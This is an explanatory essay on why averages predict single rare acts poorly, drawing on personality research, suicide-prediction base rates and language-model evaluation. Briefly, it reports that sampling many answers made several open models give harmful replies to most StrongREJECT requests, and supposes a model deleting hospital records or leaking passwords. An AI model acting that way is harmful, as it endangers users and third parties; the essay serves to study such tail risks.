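# Average Behaviour and the Prediction of Single Rare Acts in People and AI Systems

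## Averages, single acts and rare events: the basic statistics

The aggregation principle in personality psychology is that the sum or mean of many measurements is more stable and more representative than any one of them. In 1979, the psychologist Seymour Epstein used it to argue that traits, lasting tendencies such as honesty or sociability, predict how a person acts on average over many occasions but predict any single act poorly. The same gap between averages and single acts appears in the testing of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. Developers run sets of tests, called evaluations, to learn how a model behaves, and they mostly report the results as averages, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused or the share of its answers that were true.

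An average is enough for many purposes, but not in a high-stakes setting, where a single bad act does unacceptable harm. A model that behaves well in 99.99% of tests misbehaves in one test out of 10,000, and if that one act is deleting a hospital's records, the 9,999 good ones do not make up for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviour will occur once a model is in use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study two milder failures, answers that run on far too long and answers that decay into repetition. Average-case testing does not reveal these failures because they are rare under ordinary prompts, but both use a disproportionate amount of computing when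 they happen.

### Traits, correlations and Mischel's challenge

Psychologists usually express how well a trait predicts behaviour as a correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two quantities go together across a group of people. A correlation of 0 means that knowing someone's trait score doesn't help predict the behaviour, and +1 means that the score predicts it perfectly. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued that the correlations were too low for broad traits to matter much. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, the claim was that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, seldom exceed .30, or .40 at most. A situation here is a kind of setting that can recur, such as an exam or a party.

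Epstein accepted the low figures for single acts but disputed their meaning. As Krahe summarises his argument in *Personality and Social Psychology*, traits are broad dispositions, so they should be expected to predict only average tendencies over enough time and situations, not single instances of behaviour. Earlier studies had typically compared a trait score with behaviour on one or very few occasions. In another paper, Epstein judged single items of behaviour "too unreliable and too narrow in scope" to measure traits. He also warned there that inappropriate aggregation loses information and can lower a measure's reliability and validity instead of raising them.

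Averaging helps because a single act has many causes. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, explain that moods, situations and other passing influences raise some responses and lower others, and that these effects tend to cancel out over many occasions. They also distinguish temporal stability, which is agreement between measurements of the same behaviour in the same situation at different times, from cross-situational consistency, which is agreement between a person's standing on a trait in one situation and in another. Observing someone in fifty exams will give a stable picture of how that person behaves in exams, but Mischel and Epstein continued to disagree about whether it also shows how the person behaves at parties.

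### What averaging does to a correlation

A little algebra gives the size of the benefit and its limit. Suppose that each act has a score with a variance of 1, and that the scores of any two acts by the same person on different occasions have a correlation of r across people. Each score then behaves like the sum of a lasting part, which the person brings to every occasion and which has variance r, and a passing part, which is specific to the occasion and has variance 1 − r. Averaging n acts leaves the lasting part unchanged, but the passing parts partly cancel, so the variance of their average is only (1 − r)/n. The variance of the mean score is therefore r + (1 − r)/n, or (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

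Take two separate sets of n acts by the same people. Their two means have only the lasting part in common, so their covariance is r, and dividing that by the variance of the mean gives their correlation:

mean with mean = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910. If r is above zero at all, the result climbs towards 1 as n grows.

Next, swap the second mean for one new act. The covariance is still r, but the new act keeps its full variance of 1, because nothing has cancelled in it:

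mean with one new act = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

This expression approaches √r as n grows but never exceeds it. The two formulas give the following values for acts that correlate .20 with one another.

| Acts in each average | Mean with another mean | Mean with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 25 | .86 | .42 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .45 |

With 25 acts in each set, the two averages correlate .86 with each other, but either average correlates only .42 with the next single act. Years of further observation would raise the second correlation by only .03, to about its ceiling of .45. The square of that ceiling is r, so perfect knowledge of the trait would account for 20% of the variation in single acts, and the other 80% would depend on the occasion.

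The ceiling also follows from a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904. As Trafimow, Hyman and Kostyk (2023) restate it in *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales*, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the average is perfectly reliable and measures exactly the trait behind the act, the true correlation and the average's reliability are both 1, so the observed correlation is √r, where r is the reliability of the single act.

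Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives under weaker assumptions than textbooks used to require. The items in a test need not be interchangeable, or even measure a single thing. Apart from some mild technical conditions, it is enough that the items are drawn at random from one large pool and that their errors are uncorrelated. For short tests that mix several dimensions, however, the paper's simulations show that the formula can overpredict the gain from adding items. The random draw is the awkward condition when testing a language model, because developers write the test prompts and the public writes the real ones. If those are different pools, a score that is almost perfectly reliable in testing may still be a poor guide to the model's average behaviour in use.

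Trafimow and colleagues point out that adding items improves prediction when each item predicts the outcome about equally well, but that averaging dilutes an item that is much better than the rest. If one item correlates .50 with the outcome, four others correlate .10 with it, and all five correlate .20 with one another, the average of the five correlates only .30 with the outcome. This matters particularly for rare acts, since a broad honesty score could predict one specific kind of fraud less well than a single well-chosen test would.

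### When the act is rare

The acts discussed so far vary by degree, such as how talkative someone is on a given evening. The acts that matter most in a high-stakes setting either happen or do not, and they very rarely happen. Geneticists have a standard model for diseases with the same structure, Falconer's liability-threshold model. *On the relationship between the heritability and the attributable fraction* explains that the model gives every person an unobserved liability, the sum of genetic and environmental influences, and that disease occurs when this liability exceeds a threshold. The threshold's position depends on how common the disease is. The model usually also assumes that liability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. *Inequality in genetic cancer risk suggests bad genes rather than bad luck* justifies this assumption on the grounds that many small additive causes tend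 to produce such a distribution.

We can apply the same model to a rare act instead of a disease, assuming that the 0.1% of people with the highest liability commit it. The threshold is then 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. We also assume that liability correlates .45 with a person's averaged score on the relevant trait. This is generous, since .45 is the ceiling from the example above, which only unlimited observation would reach.

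In a population of one million, 1,000 people will commit the act. Suppose an investigator selects the 10,000 people with the highest scores, the top 1%. Under these assumptions, about 180 of them, or 1.8%, go on to act. That is about 18 times the base rate, the frequency of the act in the whole population, so the score is informative. But more than 98% of the people selected never commit the act, and people outside the group commit about 820 of the 1,000 acts.

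Widening the flagged group to the top 5% of scorers, 50,000 people, captures about 440 of the 1,000 who act, but the risk within the group falls to 0.9%. One measure used in medical screening is the share of true cases that a test detects when it wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* rates a share of 15% as poor and one of 80% as good, so 44% would be middling. A middling result may be acceptable when the follow-up is cheap and harmless, but it is much less so when the follow-up is to lock someone up, or when missing 560 cases is intolerable.

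Correlations are a poor guide to how well single rare acts can be predicted. The Norton chapter defends the usefulness of traits by converting a correlation of .40 into predictions that are right 70% of the time. That is a fair defence against Mischel, but the conversion assumes that chance accuracy is 50%. For an act that one person in 1,000 commits, a forecaster who always answers "no" is right 99.9% of the time and identifies nobody. The correlation is also much smaller for the act itself than for the liability, falling from .45 to about .05 when the outcome is a yes-or-no act this rare.

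The whole example depends on the bell curve and on the idea that a rare act is the far end of an ordinary tendency. That idea may sometimes be wrong. *Polygenic scores as modifiers in Mendelian diseases* describes inherited disorders in which one variant has such a strong effect that its carriers cross the threshold regardless of their other risk factors. If a rare act has a cause like that (for a language model, perhaps one peculiar instruction in a prompt), an average over ordinary occasions could contain no information about it.

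### At least one failure in many uses

The liability example concerns many people and one act each. With a language model the arithmetic usually runs the other way, because a single model answers millions of requests. Let p be the probability that it fails in any one use. The chance that it gets through N independent uses without failing is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

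For p = 1 in 100,000 and N = 1 million, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%, and the expected number of failures, N times p, is ten. If the developer had first tested the same model on 10,000 independent uses, the chance of seeing any failure would have been only 9.5%. The test would probably have found no failures, even though the model was virtually certain to fail after release. A clean record puts an upper limit on p, which engineers work out with a shortcut called the rule of three, but after 10,000 clean runs that limit is still well above 1 in 100,000.

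The expected number of failures is easily confused with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues treat the two as approximately equal, at 1, in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful answer. The expected number is one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one is 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any. The two quantities are nearly equal only when the expected number is well below 1.

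The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. Correlated failures, which share a cause, occur together, so the same average rate can produce a long period with few or no failures and then many at once.

The meaning of p also depends on which sources of chance it covers. Prompts vary, and so can the model's answer to the same prompt, since a model normally samples its answer from a range of possible ones. Eshra and colleagues vary the prompts but remove the randomness in the answers by having the model always choose its most probable next word. They stress that the resulting probability is a property of the model together with a particular distribution of prompts, not an estimate of how common the behaviour is in deployment. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and estimate the probability that the model produces the behaviour when its answer is sampled once, which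 may be called the prompt's elicitation probability.

Their results show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get round the models' training. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to every request, Llama produced at least one harmful answer on 74.0% of them and Qwen on 63.9%. The safest of the five, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

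An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and the formula applies to the judge's mistakes too. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as producing harm even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The results probably still show that many prompts that look safe after one try have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

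### Ranking, rate and the present occasion

All of these calculations involve three questions: how individuals rank against one another, how often one individual does something, and whether that individual will do it this time. A good answer to one can be nearly useless for answering the others.

Epstein's correlations measure how well people keep their rank relative to one another. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, reports correlations of around .9 between people's average behaviour in one period and in another, and describes them as correlations of relative position. The Norton chapter gives an everyday example. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue. (Fleeson doubts that the order carries over so well from a party to a seminar,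 but that disagreement is also about order.) A ranking doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs. If every model on the market became ten times as likely to leak a password, their order would not change, and neither would the correlation between their underlying rates this month and next. The model at the top of an honesty table can still have a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, or about ten failures in a million uses.

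Measuring a rate requires counting, and psychology has a tradition of this too. Krahe describes the act frequency approach of David Buss and Kenneth Craik, who counted how often a person performed acts belonging to a trait such as dominance. Such a count has a true zero, so a researcher can interpret one person's figure without comparing it with anyone else's. The counterpart for a language model is p, measured over prompts like those it will receive in use. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs p far more than the model's rank among other models.

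Two models with the same failure rate can differ completely in how much the occasion determines whether they fail. One might fail at random, once in 100,000 uses, whatever the prompt. Another might fail every time it receives a certain kind of prompt, which makes up one in 100,000 of its prompts, and never otherwise. Counting failures over ordinary use would not distinguish them. An operator who could recognise the dangerous prompts could block every failure of the second model in advance. Screening prompts would not prevent the first model's failures, so the operator would have to check each of its actions before it took effect.

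## Studies of honesty, daily behaviour and conscientiousness: what averaging predicted

Epstein and Mischel argued partly over data that other people had collected half a century earlier. The largest set came from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who tested about 11,000 American school pupils on honesty, self-control and helpfulness in the 1920s and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. Their 33 tests recorded what the children did rather than what they said about themselves. In some tests, pupils marked their own papers and could change wrong answers, not knowing that the researchers could detect the changes.

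Pairs of these tests correlated about .20 on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that a child in the less honest half on one test has a 56% chance of being in the less honest half on another, compared with 50% by chance. Hartshorne and May concluded that children mostly learn honest or dishonest habits for particular situations, with little sign of a general trait of honesty.

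Theodore Newcomb got an even lower figure at a boys' summer camp in 1929, as Mischel recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004). Newcomb asked whether some boys were more outgoing than others wherever they were. He collected daily records on 51 boys in 21 situations, including, for example, how much of the time a boy talked at meals. The average correlation across situations was about .14, and the most common value was zero. According to Mischel, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave the field for social psychology.

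*Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, a 1983 paper by J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley, re-examined the Hartshorne and May results using whole batteries of tests instead of single tests. A child's total score on the altruism battery correlated .61 with the child's reputation for altruism, and two batteries of cheating tests correlated .52 with each other. That .52 is about what the Spearman–Brown formula gives for batteries of four or five tests that correlate .20 with one another. The data were the same as before, and the correlations were higher only because the test scores were added together.

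Reputation is an average too, because teachers and classmates form their opinion of a child over months. The .61 correlation for altruism is therefore between two averages. It supports the view that some children are generally more generous than others, which Hartshorne and May had played down in their conclusion. Diener and Larsen also treat ratings in general as averages. They cite a study of delinquents in which raters' judgements of angry or defiant behaviour correlated .52 across situations, and a study of punctuality that measured single responses and found little consistency.

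The same data are much less useful to a teacher who wants to know which pupils will cheat in Friday's exam. As in the earlier example with correlations of .20, the average of five tests correlates only .33 with a sixth. A child in the less honest half on the five tests would have a 61% chance of being in the less honest half on the sixth, compared with 56% if the prediction used one test. The four extra tests add only five percentage points. Even the correlation of .52 between batteries corresponds to only 67%, so about a third of the children would change halves from one battery to the other.

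### Epstein's daily records

Hartshorne and May had given children a varied set of tests, whereas Epstein followed people through their ordinary days. *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) reports four studies in which he used daily records covering up to about 28 days. He divided the days into two sets, such as odd and even days, averaged each person's scores within each set, and correlated the two averages across people. This correlation, called split-half reliability, measures how closely two halves of the same record agree.

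The two halves agreed poorly when each contained only a day or so, and agreement rose as he added days. This was true of people's ratings of themselves, other people's ratings of them, and objectively recorded behaviour. If single days correlate .20, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of .78 between two halves of 14 days each.

Epstein did not claim that averaging made single days any easier to predict. In the 1979 paper he compared a single act to a single question in an examination. A year later, in a second part with the same main title, he applied the argument to experimental psychology. An experimenter who measures people once, in one session and with one set of materials, also has only a single item, and Epstein thought this was a major reason why so many findings failed to replicate. Mischel could have agreed with much of *Aggregation and Beyond* (1983), where Epstein went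 further and wrote that behaviour is often so specific to its situation that even highly statistically significant results will not replicate or generalise unless researchers deal with this specificity.

The 1983 paper also allows an alternative to averaging. Researchers can study events "so highly ego-involving" (so important to the people in them) that the effect of the event overwhelms the incidental influences. Epstein offered this as a way of getting reliable experimental effects. It doesn't necessarily help predict who will perform the dramatic single acts that people worry about most, because an effect can be large even when nearly everyone reacts the same way. When a fire breaks out in a theatre, for example, nearly everyone will head for the exit, so knowing a person's traits adds almost nothing to the prediction that they will too.

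Krahe describes something similar in calmer settings. At many ceremonies, the cues for how to behave are so strong that everyone conforms, so the situation predicts the act and personal dispositions hardly matter. Some intense events could instead divide people sharply, so that one occasion reveals a lasting difference between them. But showing this would require evidence about the particular event, beyond how strongly people were involved.

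Diener and Larsen's study, a few years after Epstein's, shows that averages can be stable even when single moments have little in common. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois wore alarm watches that went off at two random times a day. Each time, the students recorded what they were feeling and doing, producing 3,512 reports in total. Their three-week averages correlated .79 for positive feeling and .81 for negative feeling. When Diener and Larsen removed the influence of students' wish to look good and their personal habits in using the rating scale, the correlations fell only to .76 and .77.

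Each average covered 42 reports, two a day for three weeks. The averages correlated at .79, but running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards from that figure gives a correlation of only about .08 between two single reports. So a student's happiness at one random moment could be almost useless for predicting the same student's happiness at another. Diener and Larsen also analysed single responses directly and found that high consistency was unusual.

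These results concern feelings, which may be more consistent than overt behaviour. Diener and Larsen expected this because the rewards and penalties that shape behaviour can be specific to each situation. They also cite evidence from Epstein that feelings were more stable over time than behaviour or impulses. A steady mood over six weeks therefore doesn't show that a person's behaviour would be equally steady.

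Averages also become stable with fewer observations than other features of the same records. Shryock, Condon and Weston used two studies that sampled people's emotions in repeated bursts. They found that about 14 observations per person were enough for people's mean level of an emotion to correlate .50 with their mean a year later. The spread of people's emotions around the mean needed about 42 observations to reach the same correlation. Spread is more relevant than the mean to someone worried about extreme behaviour. Extremes themselves occur less often, so estimating them reliably presumably takes even more observations.

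### Conscientiousness at Carleton College

Mischel thought all this evidence left an important gap. A month-long diary covers a mixture of situations, so a high correlation between odd and even days shows only that the average over that mixture is stable. In *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982), Mischel and Philip Peake set out to measure temporal stability and cross-situational consistency separately.

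Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe a study of conscientiousness in 63 students at Carleton College that used 19 measures of behaviour. Undergraduates at the college had first named the behaviours and settings they considered relevant to being conscientious there, so the list did not depend on the researchers' idea of student life. The measures covered places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library, with repeated observations over a semester.

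Mischel and Peake found a temporal stability of .29 for single observations. Averaging over occasions raised this to .65, much as Epstein would have predicted, but it raised cross-situational consistency only from .08 to .13.

Part of the shortfall arose because the averages were still somewhat unreliable. Spearman's 1904 formula corrects for this by dividing .13 by .65, which gives .20, an estimate of what the correlation between two situations would have been if Mischel and Peake had observed each one indefinitely.

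To see why, think of each act as having three sources. One is the student's general conscientiousness, which affects every situation. The second is a lasting habit that belongs to this situation alone, such as always handing in essays on time while living in a messy room. The third is whatever is peculiar to the occasion, such as a cold or a late night. If we set the total variance of a single act at 1, the Carleton figures imply roughly these shares:

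- general conscientiousness: .08, the part that two situations have in common
- habits specific to one situation: .21, the difference between .29 and .08
- the occasion: .71, the remainder

Averaging over occasions in one situation shrinks the third share towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. After a hundred more observations of a student's essays, a tutor will know very precisely how punctual that student is with essays. But that punctuality is still a mixture of general conscientiousness and a habit specific to essays, and the tutor can separate the two only by observing the student in other situations.

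We can use the same shares to calculate the highest correlation possible with each kind of knowledge. The table shows these correlations for a hypothetical observer who has watched a student for an unlimited time and now wants to predict the student's behaviour in situation B, such as returning library books.

| What the observer knows perfectly | Next single act in B | Long-run average in B |
|---|---|---|
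| The student's average in B itself | .54 | 1.00 |
| The student's average over very many different situations | .28 | .53 |
| The student's average in one other situation | .15 | .28 |

These numbers depend on a simple model in which all situations are equally related. The model also fits imperfectly, since it gives a limit of .28 for two situations, while the correction applied to the averaged data gives .20. Using the lower figure would make the bottom two rows even weaker.

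According to the table, perfect knowledge of a student's general conscientiousness would account for about 8% of the variation in single acts in situation B, while perfect knowledge of the student's habits in B would account for 29%. A student's library record would therefore predict whether they will return a library book better than even a perfect personality test. About 70% of the variation would still depend on the occasion.

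### Epstein's reply and what each side established

Epstein replied to Mischel and Peake in *The stability of confusion* (1983), published in *Psychological Review*. His general position was that researchers can detect a broad trait when they average behaviour over situations as well as occasions. By that standard, the Carleton analysis was incomplete. It averaged over occasions within each situation but then correlated the situations two at a time, so each situation was still a single item.

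The arithmetic supports him. If the 19 Carleton measures, after averaging over occasions, correlate .13 with one another, two separate sets of nine would correlate about .57, and a total score over all 19 would have a reliability of about .74. With Newcomb's correlation of .14, the averages of two sets of ten situations would correlate about .62. Mischel and Shoda accept that correlations between such totals can be very high if the average correlation between situations is above zero and the total covers enough situations, and they call averaging "extremely useful for many goals". So the Carleton data are compatible with a real general trait of conscientiousness.

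Mischel and Peake nevertheless showed that a long, stable record of behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in a different one poorly, and that extending the record does not help. Epstein's daily records could not show this. An average over many situations avoids the problem only if those situations represent the ones that matter later.

Reviewers have tended to call the debate a draw. In Krahe's view, neither side could claim victory. Fleeson concludes that both were right, because traits predict long-run trends very well but do not predict or influence behaviour at a given moment very strongly. That seems fair for personality psychology as a whole, but Mischel's pessimism holds for someone who has to predict a single act.

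How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know about another person's character. The chapter from W. W. Norton argues that people who call someone friendly or conscientious usually mean to predict how that person will act over the long run, and gives choosing a roommate as an example. The example suits the argument because sharing a flat involves thousands of small acts, and an occasional lapse does little damage. The argument does not apply to high-stakes settings.

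### If-then profiles

Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested in 1974 that traits might apply only to some people, so researchers should look for consistency among those who see themselves as consistent. In the Carleton study, students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were more stable over time within particular types of situation than the other students, but they were not significantly more consistent across situations.

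Mischel and Shoda thought that these students might be noticing a pattern in their own behaviour that the usual statistics removed. If a person behaves steadily within each situation but differently from one situation to the next, the differences should be steady too. A student might reliably be more careful than most in the library and less careful than most in the dormitory. Mischel and Shoda call such a pattern an if-then profile, in which the person does X if the situation is A and Y if it is B.

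In a reanalysis of the Carleton data, the profiles of students who saw themselves as consistent had an average stability of nearly .5, while the figure for the other students was negligible. The first group may have been right that they were consistent, although psychologists had been looking for a different kind of consistency.

The main evidence came from another summer camp, where children were observed for much longer than in Newcomb's study. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. They had first asked children and staff to describe other children in the camp, and noted the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these conditions concerned whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child.

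The researchers chose five situations from these features. Three were unpleasant: another child teased or threatened the child, an adult warned the child, and an adult excluded the child from an activity for a while. The other two were a friendly approach from another child and praise from an adult. Observers recorded how often each child responded to each situation with verbal aggression, compliance, whining and other behaviour.

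All children tend to be more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation to isolate the child's own pattern. They built this profile twice, from separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two versions. If behaviour consisted only of a general trait plus random variation, these correlations should average zero.

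They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk (friendly or helpful remarks). All four were statistically significant. One child, identified as Child 9, was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, in response to friendly approaches and not especially aggressive after a warning. Averaging across situations to get an overall aggression score would treat these opposite patterns as noise.

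Mischel and Shoda then narrowed the comparison to the three unpleasant situations, where the children's patterns might be expected to disappear. The average stability was still .48 for verbal aggression, .45 for compliance and .32 for physical aggression. The averages for prosocial talk (.20) and whining (.08) were not significant. The patterns are clearest in the behaviour that most often causes trouble.

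The evidence for any one child is weaker than these averages suggest. A profile over five situations has only five points, so a correlation must reach about .88 to be statistically significant by itself. Child 9's correlation of .89 just reaches that level, but Child 28's is only .49, so it is better treated as an illustration than as proof about that child. The setting was also unusual. Mischel explains that the camp treated children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. This meant there was plenty of aggression to study, but it is unclear how strong such profiles are among other children or among adults.

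Averages can mislead even when people's profiles are only moderately stable. Mischel gives the example of two people with the same average level of aggression. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and exceptionally friendly towards people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. An employer who interviews both will see the first at his best and the second at his worst, because an interviewer has power over a candidate. More interviews would make the employer more confident without correcting the mistake. To correct it, the employer would have to find out how each treats subordinates.

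The person most likely to do something severe can even have a low average. Suppose we rate aggression each day from 0 to 10, and most people average 2. One man scores 1.5 except on one day in 200, when he meets a particular kind of public humiliation and always responds with violence that rates a 10. His long-run average is about 1.54, so he ranks among the gentler people in the group. His violence is rare only because that kind of humiliation is rare, and a 28-day diary like those in Epstein's studies would have an 87% chance of missing it altogether.

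The obvious remedy is to observe him in the situation that matters, but that may be impossible or unethical. Mischel and Shoda offer a partial solution, arguing that psychologists should describe situations by what they mean to the person rather than by place or activity. Earlier studies had used categories such as woodworking sessions, arithmetic tests and dining halls. A habit tied to woodworking does not generalise far, but someone sensitive to criticism can react to it in any of those places. If the man in the example reacts to humiliation, his response to minor slights in a canteen might reveal the tendency long before the rare and serious case occurs.

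This approach depends on finding the right feature of the situation. Mischel and Shoda warn that researchers who define situations by features that mean nothing to the people they study should expect only unstable and meaningless patterns. The approach also assumes that mild versions of a situation bring out mild versions of the same response. The camp study tracked everyday behaviour, so it gives little evidence on whether a severe act would follow that rule.

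The camp data include something close to a rare act, since only one child all summer responded to an adult's praise with physical aggression. Because no other child did this, physical aggression after praise varied too little to analyse, and Shoda and his colleagues could not compute five-situation profiles for physical aggression. What this child did would barely have changed an average over all five situations. A counsellor who wanted to know whether it would happen again would have had to check that child's records for every other time an adult had given praise.

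## Suicide prediction: a single rare act in people

A person can die by suicide only once, so researchers cannot search that person's records for earlier occasions of the same kind, as the camp counsellor could with a child. They have to predict suicide from other information, such as psychiatric diagnoses, earlier attempts, childhood adversity and questionnaire scores. They can combine many of these measures into a more reliable score, but the outcome is still a single act, and it is rare even among psychiatric patients.

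### The base-rate argument

Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) used suicide to illustrate how hard it is to predict any infrequent event. Rosen then developed the argument with the psychologist Paul Meehl in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). Meehl and Rosen held that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. They complained that publications on tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

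Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 will commit some act. A test flags 80% of these people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 100,000 people, the test gives the following results.

| | Will commit the act | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,990 | 10,070 |
| Cleared | 20 | 89,910 | 89,930 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,070 people flagged will commit the act, so the test's positive predictive value is 0.8%. It is low because people who will never commit the act outnumber those who will by 999 to 1, so a tenth of the larger group is far more people than four-fifths of the smaller one. By Meehl and Rosen's standard the test fails badly, because it makes 10,010 mistakes, while a forecaster who always answers "no" makes 100.

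That comparison gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight, which few doctors would accept when the act is suicide. But whatever weights we choose, the low positive predictive value limits what a doctor can justify doing to a person the test has flagged.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Dividing the sensitivity (80%) by the rate of false alarms among people who will not commit the act (10%) gives the test's positive likelihood ratio, which is 8. Before the test, the odds that a person will commit the act are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies them by eight, to 8 to 999, which is again a probability of 0.8%. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, work out how good a test would have to be if the base rate were 1%, which is above the risk of suicide in most populations. Raising a person's probability from 1% to 10%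 requires a likelihood ratio of 11, and raising it to 50% requires 99. They doubt that anyone can achieve ratios this large.

Even a nearly perfect test gives mostly false positives when the act is rare enough. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, quote a calculation by Craig Bryan for a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where 20% of people die by suicide, 96% of the test's positive results would be correct. Across the whole United States, where the rate is about 13 per 100,000, only 1.3% would be correct.

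### Pokorny's patients and fifty years of risk factors

The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny carried out the classic test of whether anyone could do better in practice. His *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) covers 4,800 consecutive admissions to the psychiatric service of a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston. The researchers assessed the patients on a wide range of measures, including most of those that earlier work had linked to suicide, before following them, so knowledge of who had died could not bias the assessments.

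*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that Pokorny classed 803 patients as high risk. Over the next five years, 30 of them (3.7%) died by suicide, as did 37 (0.9%) of the other 3,997 patients. The high-risk patients were about four times as likely to die by suicide. Even so, more than 96% of them did not, and more than half of the suicides were in the lower-risk group.

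Pokorny found that many individual items were substantially associated with later suicide, but he could not turn them into a usable way of identifying particular people. He tried single items, then factor scores, which combine related items, and then statistical formulas that weight items to separate two groups as well as possible. Every attempt missed many cases and raised far too many false alarms. He regarded some misses as inevitable, since patients may conceal their plans and their circumstances change. He would have accepted missing half of the deaths if the test had raised no false alarms.

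Later research makes it unlikely that a poor choice of measures explains the one failure. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies containing 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, no broad category of risk factor did much better than the others, and accuracy had not improved in fifty years. The average study lasted nearly ten years, but prediction was no better in longer studies than in shorter ones.

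These results mostly concern one factor at a time, because few of the studies examined factors in combination. Teismann and colleagues point out that no therapist would judge a patient on one or two factors alone. They also describe a meta-analysis by Matthew Large and colleagues of 37 studies that used at least two variables to define a high-risk group. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. Combining variables helped, just as adding items to a test does, but 44% of the patients who died had been outside the high-risk group.

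Clinicians, like questionnaires, often fail to identify who will harm themselves. Another meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues cite, by Woodford and colleagues, examined clinicians' predictions of which patients would do so after leaving hospital. The clinicians had judged 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves not to be at risk. About 80% of the patients they had judged to be at high risk did not harm themselves.

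### Machine learning

Franklin and colleagues concluded that researchers should move from single risk factors to machine learning, in which a computer searches large sets of records for combinations of factors that predict an outcome. Many groups have since done so. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, 2025) combined 53 such studies, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

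The most relevant figures come from cohort studies, which follow a whole group of people, so suicide is as rare in the data as it is among real patients. In these studies the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. At the studies' average base rate of 0.7% a year, that gives a positive predictive value of 6%. For hospital-treated self-harm, which is about three times as common, sensitivity and specificity were almost the same, at 46% and 95%, but the positive predictive value was 17%.

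Spittal and colleagues judge this no better than the older risk scales. They rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias, which gives no reason to expect that the true figures are higher. They also usually took each study's best-fitting algorithm and longest follow-up, and both choices tend to make the results look better.

The high accuracy that some papers report often comes from case-control studies, which compare people who harmed themselves with a chosen set of people who did not, commonly in equal numbers. With equal numbers, the base rate is 50%, and the test in the worked example, with its likelihood ratio of 8, would have a positive predictive value of 89% instead of 0.8%. Reported sensitivity was also higher in the case-control studies of self-harm, at 82% compared with 46% in the cohort studies.

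Another common measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that an algorithm gives a higher score to a random person who later has the outcome than to a random person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the pooled results, it was between 0.69 and 0.93. The measure reflects only ranking and ignores the base rate, so an algorithm can do fairly well on it while nearly all of its positive predictions are wrong.

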